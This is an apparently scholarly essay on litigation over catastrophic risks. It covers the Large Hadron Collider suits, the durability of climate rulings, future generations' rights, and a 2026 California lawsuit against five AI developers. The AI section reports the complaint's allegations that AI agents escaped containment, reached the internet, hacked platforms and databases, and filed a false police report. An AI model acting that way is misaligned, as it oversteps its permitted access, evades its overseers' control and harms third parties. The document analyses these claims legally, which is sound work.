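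### The German complaint about the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider runs through a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel about 100 metres below the Swiss-French border. It belongs to the European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN), which then had twenty member states, including Germany. The machine accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light and makes them collide.

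Under one theory of gravity, the collisions might produce tiny black holes. Most physicists thought any such black holes would evaporate at once. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and that certain very dense stars could not exist if such black holes could destroy them. A few critics still feared that a black hole would survive, grow and swallow the Earth.

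CERN itself was almost impossible to sue. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the fullest legal study of the dispute. Another group, which included the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the launch planned for 10 September 2008. The court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons, but Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* noted that it had yet to rule on the group's complaint about the right to life.

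A German woman living in Zurich tried to get round the immunity by suing her own government. She wanted Germany to use its position in CERN to limit the collisions to an energy that older machines had already used, at least until experiments had disproved the danger. In the worst case, she said, the planet had less than five years left. Courts in Cologne and Münster turned her down, so she went to the Constitutional Court, relying on the state's duty to protect life under Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. The climate complainants relied on the same duty in 2021, without success.

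The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take her case, but it began with principles that favoured her. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, current science and technology must practically rule them out. If there is an intelligible path to catastrophe that scientists discuss, or that experts at least cannot fully exclude, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop. This is much stricter than the court's usual test for the duty to protect, which Germany's climate policy satisfied in 2021.

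The complainant never got the benefit of the strict standard, because she first had to show coherently that a danger existed. The court explained what that takes:

- Pointing to isolated warnings is not enough, and neither is a general distrust of the laws of physics.
- The complainant must deal with the evidence against the warning, at an adequate level of expertise.
- The supporting assumptions may not contradict the established knowledge of the field.
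- Other people must be able to test the proposed chain of causes independently.
- The complainant cannot meet these requirements by demanding that the state disprove the warning.

Her argument relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

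She had to give such an account however large the disaster she feared. Otherwise, the court reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by claiming that it might cause a big enough catastrophe. The judges also distinguished the collider from Kalkar, where everyone accepted that radioactivity could kill and the parties disputed only whether engineers could control it well enough. In the collider case, the government denied that the collider posed any danger.

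The court also left the scientific assessment to the government. Ministers must consider every defensible scientific view, but they don't have to follow each one, and they may rely on knowledge that scientists treat as well established. Judges check only how ministers made the assessment, because a court cannot settle a scientific controversy. Even the dissenting scientists claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most scientists ruled out the assumptions behind them.

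Requiring a mechanism is a sensible way to filter such claims, but the requirement is harder to meet when warning about a new technology, because the relevant research may not exist yet. The court partly allowed for this by accepting a possibility that experts "cannot fully exclude", so a complainant does not need most experts to agree with her. But it did not say how many experts must take a possibility seriously, or how good their reasons must be. It also left open whether Germany owes any such duty when the danger comes from an international organisation.

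A German court later rejected a further claim over the collider. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an official statement that, according to the state of science, CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 ruled out a hazard. CERN had commissioned both reports. Its advisory committee of outside scientists reviewed the second, but CERN's own physicists wrote most of it.

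### Sancho v. Department of Energy

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued over the collider in federal court in Hawaii, without a lawyer. Because the United States had helped pay for the collider, they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before major federal actions.

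Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports that she held American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider because the federal contribution was too small to bring the project under the Act. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

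The claimants lost again in 2010. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that they had failed to show a "credible threat of harm" and that the United States did not control the collider. Wagner and Sancho could show neither an injury nor a government contribution to one, whereas the young people in *Juliana* persuaded the judges of both. Even a win would only have delayed American participation until officials had written an impact statement.

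### What a judge can do when every expert has a stake

No court heard the evidence about black holes in a full trial. Johnson, an American law professor, asked what a judge should have done with it. Nearly 9,000 physicists officially took part in CERN's experiments, and CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. Almost anyone who understood the question well enough to testify therefore either had a career that depended on the field or feared that a black hole would kill them. Running the collider for a while would not settle the question either, because a black hole might grow slowly and go unnoticed.

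The usual test for halting an activity also fails here. A judge weighs the harm from stopping it against the harm from letting it continue, each adjusted for its likelihood. CERN's 2008 budget was about $900 million, so suppose a year's delay would cost that much and remove the danger. If each of the 6.7 billion people then alive is valued at only $1 million, the delay would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above roughly one in seven million. Counting everyone who might live later would lower that threshold further. Almost any imaginable threat to the planet would justify an order, a result the German judges avoided by asking for a mechanism first.

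Johnson's solution is for judges to examine the people giving the assurance, since they cannot examine the physics. They would look at four possible sources of error:

- the theory behind the assurance may be defective
- the scientists may have made mistakes in their work
- they may have been too credulous, or neglected to look for problems
- money, careers or loyalty may have influenced them.

Judges routinely assess the reliability of witnesses, so this is closer to their normal work than calculating how fast a black hole evaporates. Reliability also affects the estimate of risk. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when a report is wrong, the possibility of a mistake alone puts the risk at one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.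 A judge therefore learns more from asking how often such reports are wrong than from checking the final number.

The answers are hard to weigh. In September 2008, for example, a faulty electrical connection in the new collider released a large amount of helium and tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year. The accident was good evidence that CERN's engineers could make mistakes, but it had very little to do with whether black holes evaporate. A judge who did not understand the physics could easily give the accident too much weight.

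Most people who replied to Johnson's approach argued that another institution should do the job. Euan MacDonald, responding to the blog posts where Johnson first made the argument, suggested that international regulation would suit accelerator safety better. Johnson agrees that a court could easily stop a machine that violated binding safety standards, but no such standards existed. The German judges, who were not answering Johnson, said courts have no yardstick for replacing a responsible official assessment with their own. They added that large experiments would become impossible if a judge could object whenever the majority had not disproved a purely theoretical fear.

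Johnson's four questions seem useful for deciding how far to trust an assurance, but they are a poor basis for a ban. When one institution employs or hosts most of a field's experts, they will look biased whether or not the danger is real. A judge who found a serious conflict of interest could order an independent review before the riskiest step. This would also fit the approach of Germany's Constitutional Court, which requires the state to use the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk.

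American judges sometimes stop an unreasonably dangerous activity before it has hurt anyone. This is rare, mainly because the injury is uncertain and regulators or the police usually deal with such dangers. In the 1940s a railway company in Kentucky sued a coal company that was removing the pillars of coal left in its mine. The railway feared landslides onto its line. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side, and the trial judge refused to intervene because a fatal landslide would take an improbable coincidence. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1946. The experts disagreed about the mine, as they did about the collider, but everyone knew that landslides happen and kill people.

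Johnson thought there was a real chance that courts would soon face a genuine doomsday case, and named artificially intelligent machines as one possible source.

### The suit against five AI developers

Four nonprofits filed such a case in the San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, on 12 November 2026: Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

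The suit targets companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. The suit does not claim that any public body has a duty to protect people from AI, so a win would not create a duty that binds later governments.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

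- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across the board
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain.

The claimants also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In Californian law this means something that harms the health of a whole community or interferes with people's use of their property, such as a factory that fills a neighbourhood with fumes. The claimants count computer systems as property for this purpose.

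Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. This presumably explains why the groups allege, as Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reports, that advances in AI have forced them to divert resources from planned work. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify in this way. The groups therefore don't have to show that AI will probably kill any particular person, the kind of requirement that defeated Wagner and Sancho.

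Much of the evidence concerns past events. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform. The complaint says that OpenAI noticed only days later, and that several developers then investigated dozens, then hundreds, and finally thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models had acted without human intervention. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

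The rest of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. The claimants use these statements to argue that the companies knew what they were building. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) also reports this allegation.

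The California nonprofits want the judge to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would also forbid letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, and no ruling is known as of early December.

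In some similar cases, governments are the claimants. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry. Eight other states sued in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these share human values.

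Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have also sued four of the companies, all except Meta, accusing them of illegally agreeing to restrain development. A court order to slow down could reduce this antitrust risk, since a company that obeys a judge does not need an agreement with its competitors.

The nuisance claim looks strongest on the hacking incidents, because they had identifiable victims and a judge could order better containment, monitoring or reporting. To justify a halt to all more capable systems, the claimants must also show how failures like these could lead to a catastrophe. Amodei's 25 per cent estimate does not show this, because it includes no mechanism. The companies will probably argue that legislators should decide the whole question. Californian judges may decline to use the Unfair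 Competition Law where a case would require them to settle complex economic policy.

### Expert agreement, assurances and the order sought

| | Kalkar | Large Hadron Collider | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree that there is a danger? | Yes, they disagree about how well engineers can control it | Nearly all say there is none | They agree that models have escaped control, but not on how likely a catastrophe is |
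| Who vouches for safety? | The operator, checked by a licensing authority | CERN and its reviewers; the German government accepted their view | Mainly the developers, some of whose leaders also warn of disaster |
| What did the claimants want to stop? | One reactor | High-energy collisions in one machine (Germany); American participation until an impact review (United States) | All more capable systems from five developers |

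The AI case is closer to Kalkar than to the collider case in its evidence that a danger exists. The complainant in the collider case relied on a theoretical possibility that most physicists thought they had refuted, whereas the nonprofits can point to recorded incidents. But people already knew that radioactivity was deadly when the farmer sued over Kalkar, while no AI system has yet caused the kind of disaster the nonprofits fear. An agent that hacks a library shows that its developer can lose control of it temporarily, but that falls short of a permanent loss of human control.

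The AI case also reverses Johnson's problem. At CERN, people with a stake in the project said it was safe, so a judge had reason to discount their assurances, whereas Amodei and Altman said AI was dangerous despite having a stake in it. Courts usually give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, and that seems right here up to a point. But a warning that a product might end civilisation also advertises its power, and both companies kept building. A judge would do better to ask for the companies' internal test results and incident reports than to rely on remarks from interviews.

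At Kalkar, the operator had to satisfy a public authority that the reactor was safe before anyone could run it. The judges could defer to that authority because it had a strict statutory standard to apply. Congress has passed no comparable licensing law for AI, and President Trump has encouraged companies to oversee their own safety. If the San Francisco court defers, it will mostly leave the decision to the companies it has been asked to restrain. This is a good reason for a judge to look harder at the evidence, though the judge would still lack a licensing authority's expertise.

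The breadth of the order makes that lack of expertise more serious. A court could have capped the collider's energy with a single number, taken from older machines. To prohibit "more capable" AI systems, a judge must decide how to measure capability, whether a cheaper version of an existing model counts, and whether the companies may still train models meant to make AI safer. The order would also bind only the five developers in the case, so their competitors could carry on. A narrower order might, for instance, forbid companies to run agents with internet access until outside testers have checked the containment. This would leave part of the danger in place, but a court could tell whether the companies were obeying it.

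## What decides whether a ruling outlasts a government

A state that loses a climate case can often change the law behind the ruling, which the AI developers will not be able to do if the court in San Francisco restrains them. The table compares the main climate cases as of early December 2026. A change of government means any new governing party, coalition or cabinet since the claimants first won.

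| Case | Who sued | Legal anchor | Remedy | Deadline | Change of government since | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oposa* (Philippines, 1993) | Children, also for the unborn | Constitution | Right recognised, case sent back | None | Several | The right, which citizens can invoke without a statute |
| *Urgenda* (Netherlands, 2015–2019) | Campaign foundation | European Convention | 25% cut in emissions | End of 2020 | Yes, a mild one in 2017 and others later | The precedent; the order has expired |
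| Bonaire (Netherlands, 2026) | Greenpeace | European Convention | Targets in law, adaptation plan | July 2027 and 2030 | Yes, in 2026 | Nearly all of the order, during the appeal |
| Climate order (Germany, 2021) | Individuals, many of them young | Constitution | Rules for the years after 2030 | End of 2022 | Yes, in 2021 and 2025 | National targets, with weaker rules for meeting them |
| Climate programme (Germany, 2024–2026) | Environmental group | Statute | Enough measures to reach the 2030 target | None in the judgment | Yes, in 2025 | A new programme that official experts consider too weak |
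| South Korea (2024) | Teenagers and others | Constitution | Targets for 2031 to 2049 | February 2026 | Yes, in 2025, to a friendlier party | The duty to legislate; parliament missed the deadline |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (Switzerland, 2024) | Association of older women | European Convention | Breach found, measures left to the state | None; next review by December 2027 | No | An open case |
| International Court of Justice (2025) | Nobody; the UN General Assembly asked | Treaties and custom | Advisory opinion | None | Does not apply | The rules it describes |
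| *Mathur* (Ontario, 2024) | Seven young people | Statute and Charter | Case sent back to test the target against the Charter | None | No | A case about a repealed target |
| *La Rose* (Canada) | Fifteen young people | Charter | They want a declaration and a recovery plan | None yet | No judgment yet | Undecided |
| *Juliana* (United States, 2015–2025) | 21 young people | Constitution | None; dismissed | None | Yes, three after an early win | Nothing |
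| *Held* (Montana, 2023–2024) | Sixteen young people | State constitution | Ban on considering emissions struck down | None | No | The right; new laws limit what agencies can do with it |

A ruling has to withstand any government that finds it burdensome, including the one that lost the case. The most determined resistance came from governments that had lost in court and stayed in office, in Ontario, Montana and Switzerland. A new government can even help. *From Litigation to Implementation* (Lozada Gomez and Çalı, 2025), a comparison of climate remedies, suggests that the Netherlands carried out *Urgenda* more actively only after a change of government, though this example is weak because Mark Rutte remained prime minister. It suggests the same of Brazil, where the Supreme Court had ordered the government to reactivate a neglected Climate Fund.

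### The legal anchor

The legal basis of a duty mostly determines how much of it a hostile government can remove. Ontario repealed its emissions target with one sentence in a budget bill. Montana's legislature could only narrow the effect of a constitutional right, and the Dutch cabinet has to prepare legislation under a Bonaire judgment it thinks is wrong.

Whether a ruling rests on a constitution or a statute is a much weaker guide to whether a government will act. The South Korean ruling rested on the constitution, and parliament still missed the deadline. In the Philippines, the constitutional right to a healthy ecology did little to restrain developers for decades. Germany's target of a 65 per cent emissions cut by 2030 is only in a statute, but it has survived two changes of government because neither new coalition wanted to drop it.

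Texts that are hard to change also tend to state duties vaguely. The constitutions of Germany and Montana set broad goals and leave the details, such as emissions limits and permit rules, to ordinary statutes. A government can therefore dismantle those statutes without amending the constitution. *Urgenda* is the main exception, since the Dutch judges interpreted a treaty as requiring a specific percentage cut in emissions, though only for 2020.

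### A number or date that anyone can check

Ministers can argue indefinitely about whether a policy is adequate, but it is harder to argue about whether emissions fell by 25 per cent by the end of 2020. Nepal's Supreme Court told its government to draw up climate policies "as soon as possible", so claimants cannot point to a missed deadline. Germany's parliament was given a deadline and met it eighteen months early.

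South Korea also had a deadline, which it missed. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, an annual survey from the London School of Economics, attribute the delay partly to the political instability after President Yoon's impeachment. Work on the targets continued, and in February 2026 about 300 randomly chosen citizens discussed them over several weeks, with four televised debates. They concluded that the targets should at least match a path to 1.5°C, with more of the cuts made early. A parliamentary committee received their conclusions in April, while the National Assembly was still working on an amendment.

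New York State set even clearer numbers and dates in a 2019 law, which required emissions to fall by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and by at least 85 per cent by 2050. The law gave the state's environment department until January 2024 to issue the necessary regulations. The department issued none, and environmental groups sued in March 2025. The department replied that it had drafts but that carrying them out was "infeasible" because of the cost to residents. The judge held that cost did not excuse ignoring a clear statutory command and set a new deadline of February 2026. The department appealed, which suspended the order, and Setzer and Higham report that Governor Kathy Hochul was by then lobbying to soften the targets themselves.

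A precise numerical target makes failure obvious, but a government can respond by changing the target instead of its policy. New York's targets are in a statute, which makes them fairly easy to change. The drawback of very short deadlines is that they reward whatever cuts emissions fastest. Lozada Gomez and Çalı favour staged deadlines with clear benchmarks, which would at least have given the Dutch government a reason to keep cutting emissions after 2020.

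### A body that keeps supervising

France has gone furthest in keeping judges involved. Its highest administrative court, the Council of State, found that existing measures would not meet the country's legal target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent by 2030. It ordered the government to take "all necessary measures" by March 2022 and then kept supervising the case. Lozada Gomez and Çalı see this follow-up as the distinctive feature of the French litigation, because ministers have to return to court and show progress.

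The Committee of Ministers does something similar for the Swiss case, with less power. The UN General Assembly has begun an even looser follow-up to the International Court of Justice's opinion. In May 2026 it voted by 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion, ask the Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance, and put the subject on the agenda of its next session. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which are among the governments whose cooperation matters most, voted against.

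Elsewhere, supervisors have achieved little. In *Leghari v. Pakistan*, the Lahore High Court set up a Climate Change Commission to make the government carry out its climate policy. The commission struggled to coordinate ministries that had separate budgets and priorities. Asghar Leghari, who brought the case, later complained that the "exoticised narrative" about it abroad "takes away from the truth".

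Colombia's Supreme Court ordered the creation of councils that included young people to oversee protection of the Amazon. According to Lozada Gomez and Çalı, the government held the consultations it owed indigenous communities but failed to take meaningful measures against deforestation. Regional authorities also lacked the expertise and monitoring equipment to control it.

A supervisor can demand reports but cannot supply money or trained staff. Supervision seems to work best on governments that already have both and would be embarrassed by a bad report. Even then it is slow, as the Swiss case shows.

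### Claimants who can return to court

When an obligation still had an effect years later, somebody had usually gone back to court. Greenpeace won a new order after the one in *Urgenda* expired, and most of the young people in *Held* are challenging the laws that narrowed their victory. Resisting rollbacks has become a large part of climate litigation in the United States. Setzer and Higham classify about 20 per cent of the 151 American climate cases filed in 2025, or about thirty, as attempts to stop governments from dismantling existing rules or freezing funds.

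Persistence is not enough, though. The *Juliana* claimants kept returning to court for nearly ten years and got nothing. The Ontario claimants may get a hearing about a target that no longer exists. German groups are still waiting for a decision on the 2024 amendment.

Access to court also depends largely on ordinary procedural law, which governments can change. So far they have mostly tried to shield companies from climate liability. New Zealand's government has announced a law to do this, and Bavaria has proposed something similar for Germany. A government that tried to shield itself would face more obstacles wherever a constitution or treaty guarantees access to justice.

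A ruling's chance of outlasting a government probably depends most on having a legal source that the government cannot easily repeal and claimants with the money and patience to enforce it. The Dutch and German claimants had both advantages. The Ontario group had the patience but relied on a law that the province could repeal, while Filipino litigators had a constitutional right that they seldom used to full effect. A numerical target speeds up compliance, and a supervisor saves the claimants some of the work of enforcement.

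This conclusion rests on about a dozen cases, most of them chosen because they are famous. The Netherlands and Germany are also rich countries whose ministers usually obey judges, and EU climate law pushes them in the same direction. Nobody can separate these influences with so few cases.

### What the case counts measure

Since 2015, countries' highest courts have decided 215 climate cases against governments, by Setzer and Higham's count. More than half of the outcomes favoured climate action. The rate is lower for the cases most relevant here, which challenge a government's climate policy as a whole. Claimants won 18 of the 49 such cases that reached a highest court, or 37 per cent.

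If claimants won more than half of all 215 cases, they must have won at least 90 of the other 166, or 54 per cent. That is plausible because many climate cases concern a single project or permit, and telling an official to reconsider one oil well is much less demanding for a judge than reviewing a national emissions target. Claimants do especially well in South and Southeast Asia, where many constitutions protect the environment, and poorly in North America. They also lose more often in Germany than the fame of the 2021 order suggests.

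None of these figures measures emissions. The survey classifies judgments by their direction, so a win can be a narrow procedural victory or a national target. It also counts decisions from Colombia, Pakistan and South Korea as successes, although officials in all three countries have failed to carry out at least part of what the judges wanted. The counts also leave out governments that improved their policies to avoid being sued.

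In a review included in the survey, Giuseppe Naglieri reports Voeten and Kolaric's finding that renewable energy shares tend to rise and coal shares tend to fall when claimants win a case against a national climate policy. Investors apparently expect such rulings to matter, which is useful evidence, but investors can be wrong, and share prices don't measure carbon dioxide emissions. Other studies connect rulings to new climate laws in Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands. New laws are closer to what the claimants wanted, though they may go unenforced.

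Naglieri concludes that researchers cannot yet say with confidence when climate litigation changes anything in practice. A project at the University of Bari is analysing about 500 cases, partly by reconstructing the steps between a ruling and its supposed effects. No known study estimates the combined effect of several rulings on emissions, and Benoit Mayer's detailed estimate covers only *Urgenda*.

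### The democratic objection

The better a ruling survives elections, the more open it is to the complaint that judges are governing. How fast to cut emissions is partly a question of who pays, and voters reasonably disagree about it. If a party wins an election by promising slower cuts and a court blocks them, voters do not get the policy they chose. They cannot vote out the judges, and amending a constitution usually takes more than a simple majority.

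*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), an article in the public law journal *e-Publica*, argues that fairness between generations requires strong constitutional safeguards because democracies favour the short term. But those safeguards also take divisive questions away from voters. To resolve this dilemma, the article proposes that courts treat future generations as an endangered minority when reviewing what majorities have done.

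Comparing future generations to an existing minority justifies closer scrutiny, but it isn't enough to decide a case. People born in 2080 will presumably want a stable climate, but they may also want the hospitals and technology that faster growth would have paid for. Unlike members of an existing minority, they can't tell a judge how they would weigh one against the other.

A stronger reply is that parliaments also bind their successors, sometimes more tightly than judges do. A parliament in 2040 can repeal a climate law and may be able to amend the constitution, but it cannot recover a carbon budget that its predecessors used up. A court that slows the depletion of that budget leaves later majorities with more choices, which applies the German argument about future freedom to future parliaments.

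The argument that courts should protect future generations' choices works well against irreversible harm, but it supports keeping options open more than any particular percentage cut in emissions. It also does little for voters in the meantime, who may have to pay for a distant benefit they never chose. Some of the costs are irreversible too, since money spent on closing a power station early can't be recovered.

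Courts can soften the objection by enforcing what elected bodies have already promised. Lozada Gomez and Çalı distinguish such orders, including the French one, from rulings like *Urgenda*, in which judges require new targets. The New York judge was especially careful to leave legislators time to change the law before the new deadline, so nobody could fairly say that the court had overruled them. But that also left the governor free to seek weaker targets.

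A ruling that leaves everything to later majorities will not outlast them, so courts have to balance durability against those majorities' freedom to decide. The German Constitutional Court's approach looks like the best compromise so far. It lets parliament weaken its climate goal only if it does so openly and, in most cases, gives a justification.

### Whether people not yet born can hold rights

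Judges could perhaps avoid some of these difficulties if future generations had rights of their own, since constitutional courts already protect rights against majorities. Courts in Colombia and Pakistan have recognised environmental rights of unborn generations. Pinto e Netto (2026) argues in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* that recognising such rights is a mistake.

Pinto e Netto's first objection is that nobody knows who the rights holders are. Future generations lose members every second, as babies are born into the present one. When Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor asked researchers who study the future what "future generations" meant, the answers ranged from children now alive to people living centuries from now. People born in ten years may also have interests that conflict with those of people born in a hundred. Nolan (2024), in *Children and Future Generations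 Rights before the Courts*, found that constitutional law has no settled definition of the term.

The other objection is that judges in constitutional cases often have to weigh one right against another, and for that they need to know how much each matters to the people who hold it. Pinto e Netto asks how heavily a court should weigh a legal restriction on flying for people not yet born, when nobody knows how many of them would ever fly. Talk of a single future generation can also hide inequalities between, for example, future children in Sweden and Guinea, who may have very little in common.

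We can't be sure what future people will value, but this matters less for basic needs. Judges protect strangers from poisoned water without knowing their religion or politics, and people in 2100 will need drinkable water too. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whom Pinto e Netto cites, accounts for future people without giving rights to anyone who does not exist. On his view, if there are people in the future, they will have rights then, and we should consider those rights now.

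Gosseries adds that such a right cannot include a right to come into existence. So although a policy that poisoned later generations would violate their rights, one that caused human extinction would violate no future person's rights, because no future people would exist. Only an objective duty, which needs no right-holder, can cover the people who would otherwise have lived.

Pinto e Netto thinks objective duties are enough, because constitutional rights already bind the state whether or not an individual has a claim. An earlier version of the argument, Völkerrechtsblog's *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' Rights* (2024), cites *KlimaSeniorinnen*, in which the judges required states to share the burden of emission cuts fairly between generations without saying that the unborn had rights. That is a fair reading of the case, but the argument gives too little attention to enforcement,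 since in Germany nobody can bring a complaint based on the objective duty alone.

Sulyok (2024), in *Do we have a right to live unsustainably?*, offers an alternative that depends less on whether the unborn have rights. The rule of law forbids a state to use its power arbitrarily, and Sulyok argues that courts are extending this protection to future generations. On this view, a state may weigh present needs against future ones, but it may not disregard future needs for an immediate economic gain. The judge needs to know only what the government knew about the likely harm and how it justified its choice, not what people in 2100 will want.

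Hungary's Constitutional Court has used a test of roughly this kind. Parliament had adopted a non-binding long-term forestry strategy. It later amended the Forest Act to limit officials' power to restrict logging for conservation. The court struck down the amendment because it contradicted the strategy. The judges could therefore rely on parliament's own standard of good forestry instead of inventing one.

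Sulyok presents this as a growing trend, and the leading cases fit it fairly well. But in the highest courts, challenges to a government's whole climate policy still fail more often than they succeed. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. If a government commissions a study, acknowledges the harm and goes ahead anyway, a judge may find it hard to call the decision arbitrary. If courts hold governments to their own strategies, ministers also have a reason to publish vaguer ones or none at all.

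Ontario's old target would probably have failed such a test, because the province had no apparent scientific basis for setting it so low. The repeal is a harder case, since a court would have to decide whether short-term economic worries can justify having no target.

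## Could a court require a state to guard against catastrophic AI risk?

No court is known to have ordered a state to guard against catastrophic AI risk, and no government to have set a target for reducing it that a judge could enforce, as judges in New York and Germany enforced emissions targets. Following an imaginary claim step by step is the easiest way to see whether one could still succeed.

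Suppose that in early 2027 a sixteen-year-old in Leipzig files a complaint with the German Constitutional Court. She argues that advanced AI could cause mass death or permanently escape human control, and that parliament has made nobody responsible for assessing this danger or planning for it. She wants a law that requires an independent assessment of the risk, a public plan for reducing it and regular updates to both, but not a ban on AI. Assume she is right about the gap in German law.

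### Who could bring the case

The pupil has her own right to life, so she does not have to speak for anyone unborn. It should not matter that the danger also threatens everyone else in Germany, since the same objection did not defeat the climate complainants in 2021. Her case would be harder if the danger lay in the 22nd century, but the experts who take it seriously mostly discuss a danger that is years or decades away.

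People not yet born would lose the most from extinction, but only the state's objective duty could cover them, and a complainant cannot file a complaint based on that duty alone.

Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, the first empirical study of lawyers working on this problem, draws on interviews with 53 people and five months of observing meetings of one group, the Legal Priorities Project. The lawyers' ideas include suing an AI company to stop a risky release and asking judges to recognise future generations as legal persons with standing or a right to life. The group at first thought lawsuits would be more useful against unsafe laboratories than against AI, but turned to AI as legal and political opportunities arose. Bliss eventually took part in the group's strategy discussions and broadly shares its concerns, so the study is better evidence of what these lawyers want than of whether judges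 would agree.

Daniel Bertram's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) proposes that courts hear a case about the future if the danger credibly threatens later people's democratic choice, including their power to rewrite their own constitution. A claimant would only have to make this plausible at the outset, and could still lose at trial for lack of evidence. Bertram thinks judges should otherwise hold back, because elected bodies are usually better placed to consider distant scenarios. Bertram rejects a broader rule that judges should step in whenever present decisions control future people's rights, since almost any decision could. For example, poor preparation for pandemics will harm many rights when the next one comes, but Bertram knows of no court that has intervened for that reason.

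A permanent loss of human control over AI would meet this test about as clearly as anything could, and Bertram mentions advanced AI as a threat to democratic principles. Misuse fits less well, because a terrorist who used AI to make a virus might kill millions of people and leave elections intact. Living people could still invoke their right to life against that danger, which makes the gap less important. But no court is known to have adopted the test, and meeting it would only get the pupil a hearing.

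### Article 20a and the missing carbon budget

Article 20a mentions future generations, but it obliges the state to protect only animals and the natural foundations of life. The wording would cover a virus that wiped out animals as well as people, or automated industry that destroyed ecosystems. If AI systems took power from parliaments but left the environment unharmed, that would be very hard to call damage to the natural foundations of life.

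The pupil could reply that human survival is the point of protecting nature. She would probably lose this argument, because the article would then also cover wars and perhaps financial crashes, and nothing in the 2021 order supports such a broad reading.

That would weaken her case considerably, because the argument about future freedom and parliament's duty to take into account even mere indications of serious harm both depended on Article 20a. For AI, she would have to find a new basis for both in the right to life.

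She would also need something that current law lets people use up, as emissions use up a carbon budget. Computing power is easy to count, but training a model this year does not reduce how much computing people can safely do in 2040.

A country could also set a budget for risk itself. Suppose it accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century, and each new generation of models carries a chance of one in a thousand. After *n* generations, the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so ten generations would bring the total to about 1 per cent and use up the budget.

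But a risk that did not come true does not accumulate the way carbon dioxide does in the air. If the first ten generations of models turn out to be harmless, they do not make the eleventh more dangerous, and nobody has to live under stricter rules to make up for past risks. Nor can anyone measure the one-in-a-thousand risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research.

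The closest match to a carbon budget is probably the release of AI models that nobody can take back. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If a company released one in 2027 that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, the parliament of 2035 might have to severely restrict laboratory equipment, DNA synthesis or even ordinary computers. The pupil would then be 24, and might be a biologist who could no longer do her job under those restrictions.

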